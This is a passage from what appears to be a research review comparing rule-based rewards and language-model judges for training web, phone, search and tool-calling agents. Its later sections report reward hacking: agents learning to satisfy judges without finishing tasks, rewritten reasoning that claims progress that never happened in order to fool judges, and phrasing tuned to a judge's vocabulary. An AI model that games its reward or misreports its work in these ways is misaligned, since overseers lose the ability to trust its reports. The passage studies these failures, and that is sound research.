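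Among the earlier web-agent training systems listed in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the type of reward mostly follows the type of site. AgentRL, RAGEN and WebAgent-R1 trained agents on simulated or self-hosted sites with rule-based rewards, while PAE and WebGym trained them on the live web with rewards from prompted judges. Comparing the published results of rule-trained and judge-trained web agents would therefore mix the effect of the reward with the effect of the site.

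Phone tasks usually run in emulators, which scripts can inspect, but someone has to write the scripts. In *ProRe*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) count more than 116 hand-written checks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android tasks, and argue that writing checks by hand takes too much work for large training sets.

Another option is to stop the sites from changing. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) stores the responses of real websites and replays them during training. It also uses a language model to build new sites based on real ones, which gives it thousands of environments. Answers don't go out of date on fixed sites, and developers who build a site could also write checks that read its data. The main results compare the trained agent with other web agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

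### Early judges and the evidence they used

WebRL and DigiRL, both from 2024, are early examples of systems that trained agents on judges. WebRL trained text-based agents on self-hosted websites, using a learned verifier as the reward and a set of tasks that evolved during training. DigiRL trained agents to operate phones. According to Li and colleagues, its judge is a general model that looks at the screens in order and accepts the attempt as soon as one screen seems to meet the goal.

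This kind of judge can make a new mistake at every step. If it wrongly accepted 3% of screens, independently of each other, it would accept 46% of failed 20-step attempts (1 − 0.97²⁰). Li and colleagues tested the method with a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on 1,409 attempts that the source benchmarks' rules had labeled. Their precision and recall figures imply that the method accepted 69% of successes and 34% of failures. With the same model, their own judge, OS-Themis, accepted 82% of successes and 6% of failures.

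Dai and colleagues' judge sends a second agent to check whether a task was done. If the task is to take two photos, the camera screen may look the same before and after, so the second agent opens the gallery and looks for two new photos. Checking is usually easier than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks in 6.2 steps on average, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. The judge assessed 93.7% of attempts correctly on average across three phone benchmarks. Using it to decide when an agent should retry a task raised success rates by up to 22.4%. A judge that works well for deciding on retries can still fail as a training reward, as happened with Shum and colleagues' verifiers.

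### Whether false positives do more harm

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, May 2025) tried to remove human work from both the tasks and the rewards. GPT-4o proposes tasks from screenshots, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B judges the agent's attempts. The judge sees every screenshot of an attempt but none of the agent's own text, which may claim success when the task has failed. It judges each attempt four times, with some randomness, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if all four verdicts are positive.

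A first stage of training, which used only generated tasks, raised the success rate of UI-TARS-7B-DPO on OSWorld from 17.7% to 18.2%. A second stage, in which the agent practiced on the test tasks themselves with rewards from the judge, raised it to 20.2%.

The improvement came entirely from tasks that can be completed. OSWorld also contains 30 impossible tasks, on which the agent should report failure. Judging from the published averages, its success rate on these fell from about 90% to 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge knew too little about the software to recognize impossible tasks, and that false positives made the agent overconfident. No run used OSWorld's rules as the reward, so the experiment can't show whether a programmatic reward would have prevented the drop.

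The team also concluded that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. They labeled a sample of attempts by hand and measured several versions of the judge against those labels. They then trained an agent with each version and tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the mail program Thunderbird and the media player VLC. In the table, precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.

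| Judge | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text, one verdict | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The judge whose input included the agent's text had the highest recall but produced the worst agent. The best agent came from the judge that used voting, even though its recall was the lowest of the three. A fourth judge, which saw only the final screenshot, had low precision and recall and also produced a weak agent.

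These results don't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative, because the versions also differ in their total number of errors. The percentages fit a sample with 47 successes. In such a sample, the basic judge would make 43 errors (25 failures accepted and 18 successes rejected). With the agent's text, it would make 56 (44 failures accepted and 12 successes rejected), and with voting, 38 (15 failures accepted and 23 successes rejected). The agents' success rates fell as total errors rose, so the ranking would be the same if both kinds of error did equal harm.

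The gaps between the agents are also only 1.6 points each. On the full benchmark, scores varied by about a point between repeated tests of the same agent, and they probably varied more on this smaller set of tasks.

Voting also seems to have a limit. Requiring all four verdicts to be positive left 15 of the 25 false positives, but it should have removed nearly all of them if the verdicts were independent. The judge apparently repeats many of its mistakes when it sees the same screenshots, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes.

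Li and colleagues argue for the same priority with a simple model, in which the strength of the training signal depends on D, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted. But D weights both kinds of error equally, so accepting 5 percentage points fewer failures raises it as much as accepting 5 percentage points more successes. Under this model, making a judge stricter therefore strengthens the signal only if the share of failures it accepts falls by more than the share of successes it accepts.

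The deliberately critical component of OS-Themis raised D only from 0.74 to 0.76, so it barely passes this test. A better reason to prefer strictness is how false positives affect group normalization when most attempts fail.

Li and colleagues also trained agents with different judges. They generated 96 Android tasks, used GRPO with four attempts per task, and tested the agents on AndroidWorld using its built-in checks. SEAgent is an earlier computer-use system that includes a trained judge.

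| Training reward | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent's judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI-style judge, 235B model | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Agents rewarded by OS-Themis with an 8B judge model did better than agents rewarded by the ZeroGUI-style judge with a model almost 30 times as large. On Li and colleagues' labeled Android attempts, the ZeroGUI-style judge accepted 90% of successes and 26% of failures, while the 8B OS-Themis accepted 79% and 7%. OS-Themis was stricter, but it also had the higher D (the difference between the two rates), at 0.72 compared with 0.64. Its advantage as a reward could therefore come from making less harmful errors or simply from being more informative.

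The comparison is also unfair to ZeroGUI because Li and colleagues gave its judge only the last two screenshots, which they describe as the original configuration. The published judge uses all the screenshots, and ZeroGUI's developers had found that using only the final one made the results worse.

In a larger run with 1,024 generated tasks, OS-Themis raised the 4B agent's score to 55.6%. None of the training runs used a programmatic reward. The researchers used a rule-based evaluator on 64 validation tasks, so they could have added a run with a programmatic reward if similar rules could score the training tasks.

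### Three judges on live websites

OpenWebRL tests whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one. Yang and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with supervised learning on 412 successful attempts by a larger model, then with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. In the second stage, a program checks that the agent used the required format and gave a final answer. A judge then reads the task, the answer, the last three screenshots and the action history, and decides whether the agent succeeded. This is still a judged reward because the program doesn't check the outcome.

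The default judge was GPT-4.1, which cost about $545 for the 43,200 verdicts in a typical run. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts and reasons on 12,500 attempts. The table shows how agents trained with each judge performed on three benchmarks of live web tasks. Other language models graded the results.

| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
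|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost equal, but the agent trained with the small judge scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop than the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as judge. WebVoyager has 595 tasks and DeepShop has 150, so the agent trained with GPT-4.1 leads by about 2 points if every task counts equally. Training with the small judge still preserved most of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

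A third run used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without this training, as the judge. The agent's training reward rose above that of the other runs, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web ended much lower, which Yang and colleagues call reward hacking. The judges in this experiment read the agent's final answer, so the policy could earn reward by writing convincing claims. This is a plausible cause because ZeroGUI's judge had lower precision when it saw the agent's text, but the OpenWebRL experiment doesn't test it.

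The trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 other attempts. This agreement rate measures how well the judge copies GPT-4.1, including its mistakes. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for judges, 27% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures, although those attempts came from agents with different actions and less detailed feedback.

Live sites also cause errors unrelated to the judge. Of 100 failed attempts by the finished agent, 51 failed mainly because of blocked access or other problems with the environment. An agent can therefore lose reward for actions that would have worked on another day, whether a judge or a script scores the attempt. Yang and colleagues exclude attempts from training when they can trace the failure to the infrastructure.

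### Matching actions instead of checking outcomes

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with a rule, but the rule doesn't check whether the agent completed the task. The training rewards single actions. The agent first attempts tasks on live websites, and the researchers save the situation at each step. The policy then proposes several actions for each saved situation. A judge receives the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed target marked, and decides whether the action would help. The action isn't executed, so the judge has to predict its effect.

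The baseline uses only situations from successful attempts and treats the action the agent took in each one as the reference. A program compares each new proposed action with the reference by type of action, position on the screen and any text entered. If the successful attempt at finding cheap boots sorted the results by price, the program would reject a proposal to set a price filter, even though that could work just as well. A check of the final answer would accept either method. Action matching therefore has the same weakness as rewarding similarity to a reference patch.

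To isolate the effect of the reward, He and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same situations from successful attempts. GPT-5 then graded the agents on WebVoyager by reading their full attempts.

| Training reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.5% |
| Match with the reference action | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8% |

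Agents trained with judges scored about 2 points higher than the baseline. The full PRO-CUA method reached 42.4%, 7.7 points above the baseline, by also training on situations from failed attempts, for which the baseline has no reference action. Most of its lead therefore came from using more situations. On Online-Mind2Web, however, the 4B agent trained with the rule scored 1.1 points higher than the full method.

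An outcome check would not share the baseline's disadvantage, because it can score failed attempts as well as successful ones. The experiment supports judges over action matching but gives little evidence about whether judges could replace an outcome check.

GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and the smaller Qwen model approved more than 70%, yet the agents trained on the two judges scored almost the same. He and colleagues attribute the similar scores to group normalization, which adjusts for a judge's average score. This explains only part of the result, because a more lenient pass-or-fail judge also changes which actions pass. The extra approvals would do little harm if most of them went to useful actions, or occurred in situations where every proposal passed and the policy received no update.

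### Adding milestones to a native check

Developers who have a programmatic check can keep it and also reward progress. ADMIRE, the method in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), adds rewards for milestones, which are intermediate goals within a task. Using GRPO throughout, the paper compares ADMIRE with an outcome reward and with a process reward, which scores individual steps. On WebShop, a simulated shop, ADMIRE scored 81.9%, the process reward 75.4% and the outcome reward 74.7%. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the scores were 78.1%, 76.6% and 75.8%, in the same order.

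The WebShop gain suggests that a pass-or-fail result leaves out useful information about progress, but ADMIRE supplements the outcome reward instead of replacing it.

WebArena and AndroidWorld have built-in checks, so researchers could repeat Wan and colleagues' comparison there, but none of the web and mobile experiments above does so. The table lists the designs of these experiments alongside those of the direct comparisons on software and desktop tasks.

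| Study | Training rewards compared | Grader | Result | Direct comparison of judge and outcome check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues, software | Tests, learned verifiers, hybrid | Tests | SWE-RM alone within 1.3 points of tests on four benchmarks | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues, desktop | OSWorld's rules, three judges | OSWorld's rules | SeekJudge 1.5 to 5.1 points ahead of rules, other judges mixed | Yes |
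| ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues | Versions of one judge | OSWorld's rules | 24.0% to 27.2% | No, judges only |
| OS-Themis, Li and colleagues | Three judging methods | AndroidWorld's rules | 46.1% to 51.3% for the 4B agent | No, judges only |
| OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues | Three judges | Language models | 68.4% and 68.3%, with reward hacking in the third run | No, judges only |
| PRO-CUA, He and colleagues | Action matching, two judges of single actions | GPT-5 | 34.7%, 36.6% and 36.8% | No, the rule checks similarity |
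| ADMIRE, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* | Outcome reward, process reward, outcome with milestones | WebShop's score | 74.7%, 75.4% and 81.9% | No, milestones supplement the outcome reward |

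## Answer matching, state checks and judges for search and tool-calling agents

A search agent answers questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. Its training questions usually come with reference answers, so the reward can come from comparing two short texts, the agent's answer and the reference. A tool-calling agent acts by calling programming interfaces, for example to cancel a customer's order. Code can check the agent's calls and the records they change, and a judge can read the whole conversation.

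### Three ways to score a short answer

Exact match is the strictest comparison. A program converts both answers to lowercase, removes punctuation, and gives 1 if they are then identical and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If G is the set of words in the agent's answer and T is the set in the reference, then

$$P = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}, \qquad R = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

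The third option is a judge that reads the question and both answers and decides whether they mean the same thing.

Suppose the question asks for a composer's date of birth and the reference answer is "2 June 1943". The last column of the table assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Agent's answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
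| June 2, 1943 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The composer was born on 2 June 1943 | Yes | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| June 3, 1943 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

F1 gives the wrong date a higher score than the correct sentence. If three of four attempts gave the wrong date and the fourth gave the correct sentence, group normalization would give the correct answer an advantage of −1.73. Exact match would give all four attempts 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

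The wrong date is a real example from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* by Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from SeekJudge's. They also found correct answers that scored an F1 of zero, such as "Second" where the reference was "2".

A judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to know or look up a fact such as a composer's birthday, so its task is much easier than deciding from screenshots whether a desktop agent succeeded. On 1,176 answers, a cheap model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, agreed with the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash 97.6% of the time. Wan and colleagues read the 28 answers where the two disagreed and found the cheap model wrong on 15 and the larger one wrong on 13. Two related models can share mistakes that this comparison misses, but the researchers also checked 100 of the larger model's verdicts by hand and mostly agreed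 with them.

The judge still depends on the reference answer being right. For example, the test benchmarks include a question about where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed, and its reference answer lists only one of several locations. A judge that relies on the reference may reject the others, as exact match would.

### Training a search agent on F1 and on a judge

Wan and colleagues trained the same agent with both kinds of reward. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search Google and read web pages for up to ten turns. They trained it with GRPO on questions from three public datasets, with eight attempts per question. The reward was either F1 or a verdict from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which was given the reference answer. They trained three agents with each reward and tested them on questions from ten benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the answers.

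The agents trained on the judge did substantially better than those trained on F1, though Wan and colleagues show the gap only as learning curves, without giving a figure. Their best agent answered 71.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the agent trained on F1, but the best agent also had a different training algorithm, better training questions and a more forgiving test procedure.

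A bias specific to Gemini models is unlikely to explain the result, because training on verdicts from GPT-5-Nano, a model from another company, worked about as well. Bias was a concern because the grader came from the same model family as the judge and performed the same comparison, which might have favored the judge-trained agents.

Faulty training questions may also have affected the comparison. In a later experiment, the researchers had a stronger model look for badly worded questions and wrong or incomplete reference answers, and removed 62% of the training questions. The F1 and judge runs both came before this cleanup.

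F1 measures similarity to a reference, so its weaknesses resemble those of text similarity between patches. The experiment shows that a judge can be a better reward than a similarity score, but it does not show how a judge compares with a strict check such as exact match.

### Choosing between exact match and F1

Researchers disagree about which of the two rules is the better reward. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that training on F1 instead of exact match improved average performance by up to 52.6%. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also switched to F1, because its agent had learned to write very long answers that were more likely to contain the correct one. Exact match as defined above gives such answers no reward, so *ZeroSearch*'s original reward probably accepted any answer that included the reference.

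*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with PPO and tested on seven sets of questions. The agent rewarded for exact matches got 42.2% of answers exactly right, and the one rewarded for F1 got 39.1%. The exact-match agent also had the higher F1 score, 49.6% against 47.1%.

The F1 run collapsed because the agent increasingly gave no answer, while the answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, so the agent has no reason to try. That reasoning applies at least as much to exact match, which gives zero to every wrong answer, while F1 often gives partial credit, so it doesn't explain why F1 training was less stable.

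Subtracting 0.1 when the agent didn't search and 0.1 when it didn't answer fixed the collapse. It raised the F1-trained agent's exact-match score to 42.9%, 0.7 points above that of the agent trained on exact match. The researchers didn't report a run that combined exact match with the same penalties, so this lead doesn't show that F1 is the better reward. Wan and colleagues found that a small reward for giving an answer, even a wrong one, made almost no difference.

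### The reward and the retrieval corpus

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared four reward designs, none of which used a judge, under the same conditions. Search-R1 rewards the whole attempt for an exact match. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO also start from an exact match but estimate how much credit each step deserves. GiGPO does this by comparing steps that different attempts took in similar situations, and Tree-GRPO by starting several new attempts from the same intermediate point.

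IGPO combines F1 for the final answer with a reward for each search. The search reward is the change in the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer. If a search raises this probability from 5% to 40%, the reward is ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08. Of the study's rewards, this is the closest to a judged reward because it depends on a model's estimate, but the model does not grade the attempt.

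The researchers trained agents on 9,000 questions and tested them on 4,125 others. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. Hermes and XML are two formats for writing search requests.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
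| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The simplest reward scored highest in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it with Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format but scored 15.8 points lower with the base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's probabilities are a poor measure of whether a search helped.

The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which many similar studies also use, including that of Xu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues found that it lacked the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. For 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever searches accompanied a correct guess. A judge that only compared the answer with the reference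 would reward the same guesses. Preventing this would require a reward that also checks whether the documents support the answer.

The researchers added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained the Qwen3-8B agents. The table compares agents trained with the old corpus to agents trained with the repaired one. All were tested with the repaired corpus.

| Method | Trained with old corpus | Trained with repaired corpus | Gain |
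|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 3.1 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 5.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 2.1 |

The corpus is clearly important, but Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that repairing it matters more than the choice of training method holds only for some comparisons with one model. For that model, the best and worst methods differ by 4.9 points when trained with the repaired corpus, and only two of the four gains from the repair exceed that. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the methods differ by 15.8 points.

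Repairing the corpus for both training and testing raises scores more, by 8.9 to 13.3 points, partly because the trained agent can then find documents it couldn't find before. When the researchers instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of training corpus changed scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, which supports their view that those questions caused the problem.

### Checking calls and final states

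A program can grade a tool-calling agent by comparing its calls with a reference list or by checking only the resulting database. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and get the refund on the original card. In the reference solution, the agent looks up the order and then files the return. The store requires the agent to ask for confirmation before changing anything.

| What the agent does | Calls match reference? | Final database correct? | Follows store policy? |
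|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order, asks for confirmation, files the return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up the customer's profile first, then does the same | No | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up the order and files the return without asking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks for confirmation, then refunds to a gift card | No | No | No |

A strict comparison of tool calls rejects the second attempt because of a harmless extra step, while a check of the database accepts it. Neither check detects the missing confirmation in the third attempt. A judge that reads the conversation could detect it, and so could a program written to look for the customer's consent.

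Tau-bench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. According to *Counsel* (2026), it compares the final database with a known goal state and checks whether the agent communicated required information, such as a price. The database comparison uses a hash, a short code computed from the data, according to *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026). A mismatch doesn't show whether the agent got one field wrong or all of them.

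Rewards for individual calls can give more detailed feedback. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with GRPO to use simulated versions of Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. When an agent has to create an item in each program, it earns 0.10 for each correct argument and smaller bonuses for reading a record before changing it. It loses points for missing, duplicate or invented calls.

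Training raised the average reward for creating Confluence pages to 1.00, from 0.35 for an untrained model. Each type of task had only 6 to 12 prompts, and the researchers didn't test the agents on new ones, so the result may reflect memorization.

An agent can also get a perfect score despite making a mistake. In the task that uses both programs, the positive rewards add up to 1.35, but the total can't exceed 1. An agent that assigned the Jira item to the wrong person but did everything else right would lose 0.10 and still earn 1, provided the call counted as valid. Another reward gave 0.25 for every tool call, and an untrained model earned the full score on it after making the same kind of change nine times.

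### Judged checklists

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, replaced such rules with checklists. GPT-5 read 8,000 existing conversations between users and tool-calling agents and wrote yes-or-no questions for each turn. In one conversation, a van turns out to cost more than the user's $500 target, and a question asks whether the agent proposed cheaper options. During training, a Qwen-sized judge with 30 billion parameters answers these questions about the new attempt. The reward is

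$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\,r_{t,c}$$

where L is the number of turns, r is 1 if the agent satisfied item c in turn t and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1 within each turn. An agent that satisfies items worth 0.8 in the first turn and 0.4 in the second earns 0.6.

Some items are mandatory, and failing one ends the conversation. If L counts only the turns the agent reached, as the paper's notation suggests, an agent that scored 0.8 in the first turn but failed a mandatory item there would earn 0.8, more than the agent that continued.

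The table compares supervised training with GRPO on the checklist reward. BFCL-V4 and ToolSandbox are other tool-use benchmarks, and tau2-bench is a successor to tau-bench. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Model | tau2-bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial supervised training | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| Supervised training on the checklist conversations | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
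| Reinforcement learning with checklists | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The judge itself, used as an agent | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

The second row shows that the extra conversations alone don't explain the gains. The trained agent also beat its judge on three of the four measures. Training on a judge's scores can apparently give an agent skills the judge lacks when a stronger model has written the grading criteria.

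The skills also transferred to unfamiliar tools. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a stronger model on 5,000 customer-service conversations that used the airline and retail tools from tau2-bench. Its success rate rose from 43.6% to 54.2% on retail tasks and from 22.4% to 37.0% on telecom tasks, whose tools were not in the training data. *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that the simulated customer can also use tools in the telecom tasks, so they differ from the airline and retail tasks in more than subject matter.

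Zhang and colleagues compared rewarding the whole conversation, each turn and each step, and found that giving credit more precisely made training less stable. Step rewards produced the fastest early progress but also the earliest and most severe collapse, while the agent kept improving with rewards for the whole conversation. The researchers attribute this to noise in the judge and the simulated tools, which more frequent rewards would amplify, but they didn't test step rewards without that noise. Training can also collapse without a noisy judge, as Zhao and colleagues saw with rewards based on exact match and F1.

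Zhang and colleagues didn't train an agent on a programmatic reward for comparison. Most of their tools exist only as descriptions, and a language model generates a response when no recorded one fits, so there is no database to check. Tau-bench's airline and retail tools do have a database, so the researchers could have compared checklists with state checks there if they had a goal state for each training task.

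Programmatic checks can also give detailed feedback. *VICT* (2026) traces the results of these checks, such as a forbidden database change, back to the calls that caused them. On tau-bench, its agent completed 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks, compared with 51.3% and 40.0% for another reinforcement learning method. Comparing CM2's checklists with a single pass-or-fail state check would therefore mix the effect of using a judge with that of giving more detailed feedback.

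*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) proposes a reward method for tools without a working database. A language model reads the record of the agent's attempt and infers what the database would contain, and a judge compares the inferred contents with the goal. The method resembles a state check, but the reward is still judged.

### Dividing the work between code and judges

The C-World environment of Xi and colleagues assigns each part of the reward to whichever method can assess it. It has 5,571 tools from 204 applications, and its tasks often combine several requirements. Suppose a user wants a hotel recommendation that draws on at least two sources and balances price against distance from the station. Code can check the format and order of the calls and confirm that the agent used two different sources.

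Code can't detect whether the agent used the second source, because an agent could query it, ignore the result and still pass the count. The three language models that judge task completion have to check for this, as well as whether the answer weighs price against distance sensibly and has the requested form.

The nine models Xi and colleagues tested failed mainly by breaking the task's constraints, not by calling tools incorrectly. If nearly every attempt passes the format check, group normalization removes that check's contribution, so the remaining checks and the judges determine which attempts training reinforces. Xi and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained their agents by supervised fine-tuning on C-World trajectories rather than by reinforcement learning with the combined reward.

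## Behaviors that each kind of reward teaches

Two agents can have the same success rate even if one checks its work and the other announces success without checking. Wan and colleagues, who built SeekJudge, made the most direct measurement of what a judge's reward reinforces. They scored every training attempt by their Qwen agents twice, once with the reward used in training and once with OSWorld's rules.

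### Pass rates under the judge and under the rules

Let J be the share of training attempts that the judge passes, and G the share that the rules pass. If the judge accepts a share e− of failures, and D is again the share of successes it accepts minus the share of failures it accepts, then

$$J = e_- + D\,G$$

D is at most 1, so J can't rise faster than G while the judge's error rates stay the same. If J does rise faster, the judge has started to accept more of the attempts that fail the rules, or to reject fewer of those that pass. A policy that learns to exploit the judge causes the first change.

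The table shows changes in percentage points over 75 training steps, averaged over the Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks. The "expected" column is the rise in G multiplied by each judge's D on the labeled trajectories described earlier, so it is only a rough guide.

| Training reward | Rise in J | Rise in G | Expected rise in J at fixed error rates | J − G at start | J − G at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
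| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 4 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 7 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

CUAJudge began stricter than the rules and ended much more lenient. J − G is the number of failures a judge accepts minus the number of successes it rejects, as a share of all attempts, so by the end at least 17.7% of all attempts passed CUAJudge but failed the rules. Averaged over both models, agents trained on CUAJudge scored lower on held-out tasks at the end of training than at step 15. The Qwen policy apparently learned to satisfy CUAJudge much faster than it learned to complete tasks.

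The gap grew by only 4.2 points with SeekJudge and 2.9 with OS-Themis. At the end, OS-Themis still passed fewer attempts than the rules did, so its J may have risen partly because the agent's successes became easier to recognize.

Some of the growth could have happened without exploitation. As an agent improves, its failed attempts come closer to being correct, and a judge may find nearly correct attempts harder to reject than aimless ones.

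Errors in the rules can also widen the gap. Suppose one of the 12 operating-system scripts always rejects a correct solution. If the agent learns that solution and the judge accepts it, J rises by up to 8.3 points in that task group while G stays the same. This adds up to 2.8 points to the average over the three groups, so a couple of faulty scripts could explain SeekJudge's 4.2 points. CUAJudge's 25.0 points would require faulty scripts for about a quarter of the tasks. The agents trained on SeekJudge practiced on the same tasks with the same scripts, and their gap grew far less, so rule errors can't explain most of CUAJudge's gap.

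The agents trained on the rules have zeros in the last row because J and G are the same measurement for them. The gap would be zero even if they had exploited every script, so it can't show whether they avoided reward hacking. A judge or a person would have to check their attempts separately to detect it.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a more extreme case in robotics, where a vision-language model supplied the reward for training a robot policy on an assembly task. The judge's reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task according to the environment's true reward.

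### Claims of completion

Wan and colleagues' measurement doesn't show which behavior CUAJudge accepted. Unsupported claims of completion are an obvious candidate, because ZeroGUI's agent was overconfident on impossible tasks and reward hacking occurred in OpenWebRL, where the judge read the agent's final answer. Neither experiment included an agent trained on a programmatic reward, so the agents might have developed the same habit without a judge.

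*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests judges rather than trained agents. The researchers had a model rewrite the agent's reasoning in 800 attempts at web tasks, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one attempt, the agent had to book a hot spring package from March 30 but clicked March 31. The model rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success.

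Invented progress of this kind had the largest effect on the nine judges. It raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone without new claims raised the share by 5 to 10 points. If a judge still accepts the same share of successes, an increase of 20 to 30 points lowers its D by 0.2 to 0.3. The rewritten reasoning misled some judges more than others even when their F1 scores on the original attempts were similar, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the weakness.

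Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning only partly reduced the effect of invented progress, from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini. More resistant judges often rejected more real successes.

In another test, the researchers gave two agents the same model but different instructions about how to reason. One described problems plainly, and the other played them down. Their true success rates on 50 tasks were nearly identical, but two judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points.

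These tests show that a policy could earn undeserved reward through its wording, but they don't show that training would teach it to. The experiment with trigger words suggested that the risk depends partly on how often the policy already writes such claims. Language models often describe their progress confidently, so training may start reinforcing this behavior early.

An agent can also adopt a judge's vocabulary without making false claims. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that looks for defects in code. One modification raised the agent's score by matching the judge's phrasing, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. The judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories the researchers had used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

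### Persuading a second judge

A second judge can catch reward hacking only if the same tricks don't work on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the tricks also worked on the second judge. They trained chat models that write a single response, not agents that use tools.

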